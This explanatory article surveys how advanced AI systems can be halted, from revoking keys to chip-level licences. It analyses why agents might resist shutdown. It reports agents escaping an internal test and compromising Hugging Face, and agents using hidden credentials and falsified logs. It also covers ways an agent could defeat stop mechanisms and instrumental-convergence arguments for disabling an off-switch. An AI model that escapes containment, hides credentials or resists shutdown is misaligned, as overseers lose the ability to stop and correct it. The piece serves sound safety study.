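# Halting advanced AI systems: whether people can do it reliably, and whether the ability survives commercial pressure

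## What it means to halt an AI system

Halting an AI system means making it stop acting and keeping it stopped until someone entitled to restart it chooses to. Shutdown capability is the ability of people and institutions to do this promptly. An off-switch, or kill switch, is any particular mechanism they could use, such as revoking the system's passwords, ending its processes or cutting its power. Refineries and chemical plants already rely on kill switches. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2026) applies the industrial idea to AI, describing a kill switch as a way for an organisation to rapidly shut down whatever processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event.

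People worried that an off switch might not be enough long before today's AI systems existed. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, Alan Turing said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we would still feel humbled as a species. Nine years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off", because a machine that works through its data faster than people can follow leaves them without the information they need to act. In one of his examples, which involves no intelligent machine, the owner of a bottle factory running at maximum output goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

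### How a model runs

A trained model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. The weights do nothing while stored on a disk. To produce a reply, a computer takes in text, does a great deal of arithmetic with the text and the weights, and outputs the reply a fragment at a time. This process is called inference. Each running copy of the model is called an instance, and no instance is the original. An instance can serve only a limited number of people at once, so a developer with millions of customers loads the same weights onto many machines in several regions and adds more when demand rises. Thousands of instances of one model may be running at any moment.

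Not all copies of a model are held by the company that trained it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the company serves its Claude models through its own interface, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, on three different makes of chip. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper on cutting the electricity to an escaped system, concludes that many more buildings could therefore run a given model than could have produced it, and that the smaller ones are harder to spot.

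A plain chatbot only returns text. An agent is a model that takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. It does this through its harness, the software that passes it messages and carries out its actions. A model asked to send an email only outputs a request, as the law professor Oren Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop*. The program that holds the email account, which is conventional software, sends the email. The system's operator, the person or organisation that runs it and is entitled to stop it, can revoke a credential, close an account or cut a connection, and the action stops whatever the model outputs next.

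This is good news only if the operator controls every harness involved. If an agent has obtained passwords without anyone knowing, or has started a second copy of itself on someone else's machine, closing the first program leaves the rest running. Halting is harder still when there are many agents. In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test with some 1,200 agents that it meant to keep apart from one another. By Perez's account they found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Halting the system in this case meant stopping hundreds of instances, and Hugging Face was the first to cut them off, without knowing whose they were. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

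### Degrees of stopping

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in the summer of 2026, would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products, as Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026). Throttling a system means slowing it, for instance by capping how many requests it can handle per minute. Suspending it means pausing it or cutting off some of its users, with the expectation that service will resume. Shutting it down means ending every instance.

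Withdrawing a model from sale is a separate, commercial act that ends customers' access but need not affect the copies a developer runs for itself. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Because the weights still existed, access could return in stages within three weeks, ending with a worldwide release of Fable 5 on 1 July. A similar withdrawal would not have stopped the OpenAI agents of the following month, because they were running in an internal test.

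Deleting a file of model weights prevents anyone from starting a new instance from that file, but an instance that has already loaded the weights into memory can keep running, so deletion has to come with a shutdown. It also has to reach every copy. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis warn in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) that once malicious actors or the public have the weights, preventing their use becomes very hard.

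Any of these measures can be narrow or broad. An engineer may disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and Ji and colleagues point out that broader action may cause more disruption to people who had nothing to do with the incident. Stopping a system abruptly can also cause harm. Perez compares the problem with a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can release the gas or pressure that the operators were trying to contain. Similarly, stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's files or money may create new problems.

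### Six conditions for a successful stop

Perez argues that a switch is a technical artifact, whereas stopping is an institutional practice. He examines any stop by asking what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts. Applied to each stage of a stop, from the first sign of trouble to the period afterwards, his questions expand into six conditions, all of which must hold.

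1. Someone notices. The agent may conceal what it is doing, or nobody may be watching closely enough. There may also be no single moment to notice: an assistant can drift beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, with no step that would justify a halt on its own.
2. Someone decides. Airline rules require pilots to break off an unstable landing approach and go around again. Only about 3% of unstable approaches end that way, according to a Flight Safety Foundation project that Perez cites, although the pilots have both the means and the instruction.
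3. That person has the authority. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. The office version is an engineer on the night shift who can see the trouble and lacks the permissions to end it.
4. A mechanism reaches every relevant instance. The company that controls the useful switch may not be the one that built the model, and a developer's own shutdown fails if copies are already running on infrastructure that the developer does not control. "Relevant" is doing some work here. A fault in one customer's agent is no reason to stop the model for everybody.
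5. The agent does not defeat the mechanism. It might disable the program that is supposed to end it, or fall back on credentials that nobody has revoked. Researchers who work on corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction without obstructing it, want to secure this condition from inside the model.
6. The system stays off. If an agent can re-establish itself on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order, pulling the plug is unlikely to work, as Colgan and colleagues concede at the outset of their study of pulling the plug. Ordinary software can undo a stop as well, when tasks that the agent scheduled earlier start on time. Somebody therefore has to check that the halt took effect.

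A stop can meet all six conditions and still come too late to help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that other people and systems may already have acted on what an AI system produced, and switching off the original does not reverse the consequences. Perez's example is an agent that diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants. After the agent is halted, the plants are still down, and the water does not return for days.

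### The arithmetic of a chain

A halt succeeds only if every condition holds, so the chances multiply. Suppose the operator's authority is beyond doubt, which leaves five steps, and each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. The halt then succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so nearly one attempt in four fails even though no single step looks weak. At 99% per step, the halt succeeds about 95% of the time. To reach 99% overall, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time. If authority is also in doubt and holds 95% of the time, the 77% drops to about 74%. These percentages are invented to show how the chances combine.

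Backups can make a halt more reliable. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques, each of which fails one time in ten and any one of which is enough. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. An operator can add backups to each step in the chain for the same reason. Two monitors that each miss 5% of incidents will both miss only 0.25% of them, and if every one of the five steps had a backup of that quality, the whole stop would succeed almost 99% of the time. Both results depend on the failures being independent. Dung and Mai note that if the ten techniques always fail on the same occasions, the chance of failure is back at one in ten.

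A common cause that lowers the odds of every step in the chain at once, when a stop matters most, does more harm than correlation alone. Five steps that always failed together would succeed 95% of the time, compared with 77% if they failed independently. A capable agent could be such a common cause. Colgan and colleagues list ways in which measures gentler than cutting the power might fail: the developer is unwilling or unable to act; the system has turned its own credentials and monitoring against the people in charge; nobody can agree in time that things have gone far enough. One agent could bring about all of these by deceiving or coercing the people who would give the order, or by feeding them false logs. The combination would then be "not a conjunction of bad luck" but something a hostile system would try to arrange. If the agent lowered each of the five steps from 95% to 70%, the chance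 of a successful stop would fall from 77% to 17%.

A business motive can affect the chain in the same way, without anyone plotting it. A company that earns money for every hour a system runs has a reason to spend little on monitoring and to ask for strong proof before a halt. It also has a reason to avoid interrupting customers to test the switch, and to restart quickly after a halt. Dung and Mai list seven general conditions that could undermine many safety techniques at once. The first is an unwillingness to pay the "safety tax", meaning the performance, money or time given up to make a system safer. They write mainly about how to train safe models and touch on shutdown only briefly, but halting a system is a very clear case of the tax.

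This limits what a shutdown drill can establish. When engineers rehearse with a cooperative agent and no revenue at stake, they learn how often the steps succeed without either common cause of failure. That is useful to know, but it may be a poor guide to how often the steps would succeed if the agent were uncooperative or revenue were at stake.

### Three separate questions

People arguing about off-switches often don't distinguish between whether a switch exists, whether it would work, and whether anyone would use it. "You can always unplug it" is a claim about whether a switch exists, while experiments in which a model sabotages its own shutdown program are about whether the switch works. Neither provides much evidence about whether anyone would use it.

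Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, distinguishes the three in his remarks to Hall. A local cut-off is probably trivial to build: "You literally unplug a cable." A worldwide one would be almost impossible, though he thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. Even where a switch is trivial to build, he says, the incentives are against using it, because a shutdown harms competitiveness and disrupts operations.

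Someone can throw an off switch without stopping the system. Colgan and colleagues describe two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. A working switch can also go unused, as in an escalator accident that Perez describes. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and the steps caught his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, although there was a marked, working stop button beside them that anyone was allowed to press. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

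## Where a running system can be stopped, and when it is out of reach

The riders in the station near Boston had to find only one button, which controlled one machine. An AI agent depends on a program on somebody's computer, a set of passwords, a customer account, a service that runs the model, network links, chips and electricity. Each of these may belong to a different company. Anyone who can take one away can stop the agent, or at least stop it from having any effect.

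In a kill-switch study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise and colleagues call these places intervention levels. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people or companies with technical control of the switch. An owner may have had no part in developing the AI. For instance, a network operator can temporarily block a single address or cut the connections between many. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that he would call a kill switch "an ecosystem of actions".

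### From one program to the power supply

The narrowest stop ends the agent's own program. The business or person running the agent controls it, and a well-built one acts in a fraction of a second. Stephen Bigelow, an editor at the trade publication TechTarget, describes several versions. A soft pause suspends one task or queue so that work can resume once someone has fixed the problem. A hard stop ends the program, cuts its network connections and revokes its keys. A circuit breaker halts the agent automatically when, for instance, it exceeds its spending limit. These stops disrupt little outside the agent except whatever it was halfway through doing.

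The stop switch has to be outside the agent. If the check for a stop signal is in the agent's own code or instructions, the agent may skip or edit it, so TechTarget recommends a separate control system. But a stop command sent over a network will not arrive if the network is down. The remedy is for an agent that loses contact with its control system to drop into a locked or limited mode. Emergency-stop buttons on factory machines work the same way. Their circuit is normally closed, so a broken wire stops the machine instead of disabling the button.

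An operator can also leave the program running and revoke its access keys, so that its requests fail. If a customer-support agent starts issuing refunds that company policy forbids, the operator can withdraw its access to the refund tool. The company whose service the agent is using can also refuse the key. Hugging Face did something like this when it cut off OpenAI's agents. Revocation is fast, but it also disables any other software that shares the key, and it fails if nobody knows the key exists. Colgan and colleagues report that AI agents have already acquired and used credentials and accounts that their operators didn't know about.

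One level up, the developer can close a customer's account or block its access to the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. The customer doesn't need to cooperate, and its next request fails. Every other product the customer built on that account also stops working. A person whose account is closed may come back under another name. A developer may also not know enough about its users to tell which accounts to close, and for that reason Anthropic could not simply close the accounts of foreign nationals in June 2026.

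Anthropic therefore had to act on the inference service, the machines that run the model for everyone. The developer controls this service, along with any cloud company that serves the model on its own machines. The developer can act quickly, but every customer loses the model at once, including those with no connection to the incident, and copies running elsewhere are unaffected. Colgan and colleagues place this model-level shutdown third on a six-step ladder of responses, after monitoring and revoking credentials.

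Cutting the network leaves the model running but unable to reach its tools or users. Inside a data centre, this may mean pulling a cable. From outside, it means asking or compelling several parties to act: the companies that carry traffic between networks, the exchanges where networks meet, and the landlords of shared data centres. All of them have to act, because one missed path keeps the model connected. Other tenants on the same links lose their connections too.

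The operator of a data centre can switch off a single chip, a server or the whole building. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), note that cameras or inspectors could confirm that particular chips are unplugged, and that changes in power draw or cooling might show it from outside. Shutting down a whole building requires disconnecting the backup supply as well as the main one. An electricity company controls only the grid connection, so cutting it may just start the backup generators. If the cut works, it also stops everything else in the building, so Scher and Thiergart want important non-AI computing kept in separate data centres. The data-centre operator might be unwilling to act, unreachable or compromised, and Colgan and colleagues add that a court order to overcome this would take time.

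The broad switches therefore tend to be slow. A company can end its own agent's program in under a second, but cutting the power to somebody else's building may involve lawyers, a utility and a landlord. This arrangement works well for small incidents but badly for an escaped agent, which the fast, narrow switches may no longer reach.

Feldgoise and colleagues list what people need to know before they can choose a level: where the incident is coming from, which mechanism would end it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them, and how anyone will verify that it worked. If a criminal is using a commercial model through an ordinary account, the developer can probably establish all of this in an afternoon. If an agent has left its test environment without its developer noticing, nobody can tell even where the incident is coming from. Feldgoise and colleagues expect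 that case to need several broader switches at once and more coordination between their owners. The bills now before legislators would require developers to keep some of these switches, but developers can only promise to operate the ones they own.

### What the process industries measure

Chemical plants have faced this problem for much longer. A safety instrumented system, the kind of emergency shutdown found in refineries, has three parts: sensors that detect a dangerous condition, a processor that decides whether to act, and a final element, usually a valve, that stops the process. The system rarely has to act, so a part can break without anyone noticing.

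*Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), separates safe failures from dangerous ones. A safe failure stops the plant when nothing is wrong (a "spurious trip"), while a dangerous failure leaves the safety system unable to stop the plant when it should. If the system's diagnostics miss a dangerous failure, it stays hidden until a test or an emergency reveals it.

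Engineers express this risk as the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the shutdown system fails when somebody needs it. The international standard IEC 61508 uses the average of this probability to sort systems into four safety integrity levels, which The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) sets out as follows.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
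|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

For a single switch, a short formula gives a good estimate. Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, and every T years someone tests the switch and repairs any fault. Just after a test the switch works. The probability that it has broken then climbs in nearly a straight line and reaches about λT just before the next test. An emergency could come at any point in between, so the average probability of failure is about half the peak:

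average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

Suppose a switch has 0.1 hidden failures a year, or one every ten years on average. With yearly tests, the formula gives 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5%, which is level 1. Monthly tests give 0.1 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.4%, which puts the same hardware at level 2. Weekly tests would barely bring it to level 3. If nobody tests the switch, the linear formula no longer holds, but the probability that it has failed keeps rising and reaches 63% after ten years.

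The formula assumes that a test finds every fault, but HSE's inspectors have seen tests that don't. Engineers cannot fire some components without destroying them, and they cannot test others in the usual way while the plant is running. Suppose the monthly tests can reveal only 85% of the possible hidden failures, and the other 15% stay hidden until engineers rebuild the switch after five years. The average probability of failure is then 0.1 × (0.85 × 1/24 + 0.15 × 5/2), or about 4%. That is roughly ten times the figure for perfect monthly tests and nearly as high as the figure for perfect yearly tests. More frequent testing would barely help, because almost all of the 4% comes from faults the test cannot find.

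The 61508 Association works through a realistic case with three pressure sensors, duplicated electronics and two valves. In the first calculation, which allows for faults that disable several matching parts together, the system reduces risk about 777-fold, and the valves account for about four-fifths of the remaining failure probability. The reduction falls to 717-fold assuming that these shared faults are 50% more common among the sensors and their input modules, which are installed in threes. It falls to 295-fold when the calculation also allows for tests that miss some faults. For example, one test method does not check whether a closed valve still leaks internally.

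A company with AI agents could use the same approach. TechTarget recommends shutdown drills on agents in live use, to measure how fast the switch acts, confirm that the credentials have been revoked and check that the agent cannot bypass the signal. A drill that revokes the agent's main key but never looks for others would resemble the leaking valve. Some parts of the chain will be hard to test, because rehearsing the shutdown of a whole inference service cuts off customers and costs money.

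The numbers transfer less well to software, because a constant failure rate describes hardware that fails at random. Software mostly breaks when people change it, so an AI company's switch is likely to fail because an engineer gave an agent a new key or because the person on the emergency contact list has left. Testing after each change may therefore matter more than testing on a fixed schedule. An agent that interferes with its own shutdown would be a different sort of failure, and no value of T would let us estimate its probability.

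People will also want to limit how sensitive the switch is, because the easier it is to trigger, the more often a faulty monitor or a forged stop request will stop the system needlessly.

### Copies that the developer cannot reach

All this assumes that someone who wants the system stopped controls something it depends on. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, gives up that control on release. It can take down the download page, but everyone who already has the file can keep running the model, modify it and pass it on. Usually this does no harm. A person whose own copy misbehaves can close the program, and in that sense an open-weight model on a laptop is easier to stop than a commercial one. Stopping a copy is harder when the person running it doesn't want to stop it or doesn't know that it is running. Closing accounts with the developer doesn't stop it. Other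 people can then stop it only through the network, the hardware or the power supply, and to do that they need to know where the machine is.

Stolen weights put the developer in the same position, but a thief will also hide the machines, and the developer may not know about the theft. Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, list several precautions, though none can recall a file that has already spread. Governments could require stronger security around weights and restrict the open release of models with high-risk abilities. Developers could offer structured access, which means running a dangerous model for a limited set of users instead of handing over the file. More speculatively, they might build models that run only on particular hardware, so that a leaked file would be of little use elsewhere.

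A copy can also be out of reach without having been leaked, stolen or published. In a scenario by Colgan and colleagues, a developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or the hardware. The agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself that nobody has a complete list of. The developer has no way to shut the agent down, and the firm doesn't know it needs to because falsified logs hide the problem. Colgan and colleagues chose this case because the machines are all in one place, so cutting the power could still work.

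If an agent sets up copies of itself on strangers' machines, each owner can stop the copy on their own machine once they know about it. Finding the copies is harder. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing network addresses and using tools that recognise AI-written text. In their optimistic case, the system has reached only a few data centres, which investigators easily locate and shut off. In their pessimistic case, many copies run on ordinary people's computers or across a network of hijacked machines, and finding them might be "effectively impossible".

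Meanwhile, several measures could slow the system's spread. Cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms could check customers' identities more strictly, making it harder for the system to obtain computers and money. Security teams could look for weaknesses in widely used software before anything exploits them. Barnett and colleagues also want circuit breakers in stock markets, power grids and supply chains, which would limit the damage even if nobody has yet found the system causing it.

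### RAND's global options

Barnett and colleagues name a few last resorts for shutting down a system that has spread widely beyond data centres, but say it is unclear whether such a shutdown is technically feasible. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined some of the same options for RAND. He considered only the most extreme case, in which an AI system has spread or is about to spread around the world and presents an imminent, catastrophic danger. He also considered only measures with global reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice. He therefore excluded cutting power to particular data centres, though he thinks this would usually be better if anyone knew which ones to cut.

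The most drastic measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the atmosphere so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer doubts that this would work. Each pulse is strongest over an area of around 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take some 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. Buildings also weaken the pulse, by about tenfold if they are windowless and have metal siding, and a large data centre may be better shielded than the hospitals and homes around it. Only an actual detonation would show how much damage the pulses would do. The attack could also wreck the electricity and communications people would need to fight the AI system, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike and respond in kind.

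Shutting down the internet would at least leave the hardware intact. Vermeer considers doing this through the systems that route traffic between networks, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, or the physical exchanges and undersea cables. To halt routing, the US government would need to control nearly all the biggest network companies at once, and most of them are probably abroad. The directory looks easier to shut down, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its 13 root servers have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI system may be able to use the numerical addresses directly. The physical links include more than 1,000 exchanges and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the key cables would probably disrupt most traffic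 without ending it.

These internet measures would only contain the system. Its existing copies would still be running, and people would have to coordinate the search for them without the internet.

Vermeer's remaining option is to use other software against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would be self-copying programs that spread to the same machines and use up the computing power. "Hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the rogue system and delete them. He considers these tools highly speculative, but relatively more likely to be effective than the other options. A hunter would have one advantage, since its owners could give it whole data centres while its target had to rely on hijacked machines. It would also have to be capable enough to win and remain under human control, and Vermeer is not sure that the two are compatible. Ideally, he would build a kill switch into the vermin so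 that people could remove them afterwards, but he calls it optional, partly because the rogue system might find it and use it.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against a system that has spread worldwide, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. The first conclusion depends heavily on the scenario. He excluded slower, local and cooperative measures, which are the most likely to work, so his result does not show that AI systems in general cannot be stopped. It does count against any policy that treats a global off-switch as a backup for failed local ones.

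### What a halt would require in advance

Barnett and colleagues examine what governments would need in place to halt dangerous AI development and use by agreement. They grade each measure for technological readiness. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means the measure needs significant effort in practice, and "low" means not even a working prototype exists. They describe these 2025 grades as preliminary.

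Measures that rely on people and buildings get good grades. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and restricting chip use at the data-centre level get a high grade, while securing model weights and gathering chips into a small number of registered data centres get a medium one. Location tracking built into chips, control through hardware features or monitoring software, and any attempt to monitor consumer computers get a low grade. Monitoring consumer computers matters most for open and stolen weights, because a halt that covers only data centres will not stop a dangerous model once it can run on home computers.

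Barnett and colleagues then compare five plans. One is a moratorium on producing new AI chips, enforced through the few dozen factories able to make them. Another, the "Last-minute Wake-up", assumes that governments do very little until AI has caused substantial harm, then carry out an emergency shutdown and build a global monitoring system afterwards. The other three come from earlier proposals by other groups. All five require substantial control over chips, and most depend on some measures with low grades. The grades cover only technical feasibility. Limiting the release of open models is rated high because nothing technical prevents it, whether or not rival governments would agree to it. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI, but argue that waiting would require more invasive control later, if control were still possible.

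### Off-switches inside chips

An off-switch built into the chip would, in principle, work even on hardware whose location nobody knows. CNAS (2024), a think tank in Washington, proposed "operating licenses" that a chip's manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. It noted that some commercial hardware already works this way, and suggested limiting the licences mainly to the specialised data-centre chips that US export controls cover. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its owner gets another licence.

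The quickest version would use firmware, the basic software built into a chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) estimates that existing chips with common security features could support licensing within a year. Someone with physical access and expensive equipment might still defeat the licensing, though perhaps not reliably on thousands of chips.

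*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) then proposed a harder target, with thousands of small "security blocks" scattered through every new chip, each controlling a simple operation the chip needs. A block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever is authorised to approve the chip's use. The approver signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence. If the signature is valid, the block adds to a stored allowance, which every operation reduces. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. An old licence cannot be reused because the next random number will be different. Each block needs around 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

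Petrie chose this design, a dead man's switch, because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place, whereas withholding a signal works wherever the chip is. The design is also harder to defeat. An attacker in computer security usually has to succeed only once, but here they would have to get past thousands of separate blocks without damaging the chip.

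Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, opposes building kill switches into them. Its statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, written by David Reber Jr., argues that a hardwired off-switch is a vulnerability and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's chips run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so anyone who seized such a switch could do enormous damage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company published the statement after Chinese regulators summoned its executives over suspected tracking features, and while US policymakers were considering their own hardware tracking requirements.

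Reber cites as a precedent the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to provide encryption that the government could unlock. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and its mere existence undermined users' trust. He rejects the comparison with wiping a lost phone remotely, because phone owners choose that feature and control it. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) notes that the company also distinguishes software flaws, which can be patched after a product is sold, from flaws in hardwired circuits, which cannot.

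Some of Nvidia's argument does not apply to Petrie's design, which has no secret backdoor and doesn't store the signing key on the chip. A licence limited to data-centre chips would also not affect the scanners and cars. The complaint about a single point of failure is much stronger, because however many blocks a chip has, they all depend on whoever holds the signing keys. Petrie accepts that a thief with those keys could issue unlimited licences, and that an attacker who destroyed every copy would disable the chips permanently. He proposes splitting authority among several independent parties, keeping backups in different places and using different keys for different batches of chips. These are sensible precautions, but they rely on an institution that does not exist yet to protect the keys. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the question, since foreign customers may not buy chips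 that an American authority can turn off. That interest is a reason to check its argument carefully, but not to dismiss it.

Any licence length is a compromise between stopping a chip quickly and keeping it running through network faults. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall a signal that each chip must receive every minute. The chip would stop almost at once if the authorities withheld the signal or a network fault blocked it. Petrie suggests licences lasting days, to leave time to restore a broken connection. A runaway system could then keep computing for days after someone decided to stop it, unless a person reached the machine first.

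Even a perfect off-switch in new chips would leave gaps. Chips already in use contain no security blocks and will go on working for years. Petrie's main goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, a scale relevant to training a large new model, but someone who has stolen a trained model can run it on far fewer.

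## Why an AI agent might resist being stopped

Revoking a key or ending a program is straightforward if the agent does nothing to prevent it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out in *The shutdown problem* (2024) that MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, almost certainly doesn't know that people could switch it off, and couldn't interfere if it did. Once an agent knows about its off-switch and has the tools to reach it, whether it stops depends on its goals as well as on people. Here, saying that an agent "wants" or "prefers" something means only that it acts as if it does, in the way that MuZero acts as if it values rooks above knights.

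### The coffee robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in a March 2008 talk, and later posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play while it is off, so it would rate any action that lets someone turn it off as very bad, and a sufficiently capable robot would try to prevent that. His *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues further that if the robot expects its owner to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the owner, and nothing in a goal that consists only of chess counts against murder.

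In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea as instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, gaining resources and keeping one's present goals. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) quotes the best-known illustration, from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. A robot told to fetch coffee needs no survival instinct to work out that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so disabling its off-switch becomes part of the job. Russell expects the same of "more or less any definite objective". Conitzer stresses the "more or less" because a machine whose goal is to be switched off would be an exception.

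Suppose the robot delivers the coffee 95% of the time if nobody interrupts it, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, the coffee arrives with probability 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. If it can disable the switch first without hindering the delivery, the probability is 95%. A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee will therefore disable the switch. It will still do so if the extra work cuts its chance of success to 80%, but not if the work cuts it to 70%.

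### Whether staying on is worth the cost

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's definition combines: that survival or power would help agents achieve their goals, and that agents will actually pursue survival or power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) applies the point to off-switches. An agent may have several goals, and staying on could serve one while damaging another, such as respect for what people want. If the coffee robot counts tampering with its switch as a loss worth 0.3 of a coffee, disabling the switch is worth 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65, which is less than the 0.76 it gets by leaving the switch alone.

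Even a single-minded agent has to consider whether gathering resources would get in the way of its goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, yet he isn't at all likely to try to become one. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by stopping to hoard resources. Gallow then assumes, in Bostrom's favour, that we should treat a superintelligent agent's desires as a random draw from all possible desires. He still finds no better than even odds that the agent's choices will promote its own survival. He does find a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later. He treats this as different from a bias towards survival, though he accepts that the two may overlap in particular decisions. Shutdown looks like an obvious example, since an agent that is off has no choices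 left.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends convergence. It defines power roughly as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, and proves that an agent with random goals tends to choose more of it, at least where one option clearly gives more power than another. Often neither option clearly does, because an agent that would be content with almost anything mainly wants to rule out a few bad outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants to raise the chances of a few very good ones. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and may predict little about agents in a world with many other agents, where seeking power is risky.

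Today's commercial agents operate in a world crowded with other actors. But an agent may be able to avoid a shutdown by editing one script, without taking over anything. Resisting shutdown can be far easier than seeking power, so doubts that agents will seek power only partly apply to whether they will resist being stopped.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith expects incentives to seek power to show up by default in systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives. He also allows that training such systems not to seek power may not be very hard if people actively try. An incentive to seek power gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, but the strength of that reason depends on the agent's other goals.

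### Thornley's shutdown button

Thornley examines what follows when an agent has a preference about being shut down. He wants to solve the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

In the setting for his main theorem, the agent can do one of three things. It can leave the button alone, in which case people press it with some probability. It can try to prevent the pressing, which lowers that probability, or try to cause it, which raises it. The choice affects nothing else about what happens afterwards. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

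- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would do next after each action.
- It has no objection to tampering with the button as such, and cares only about what follows.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind how probability is divided between them.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
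- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.

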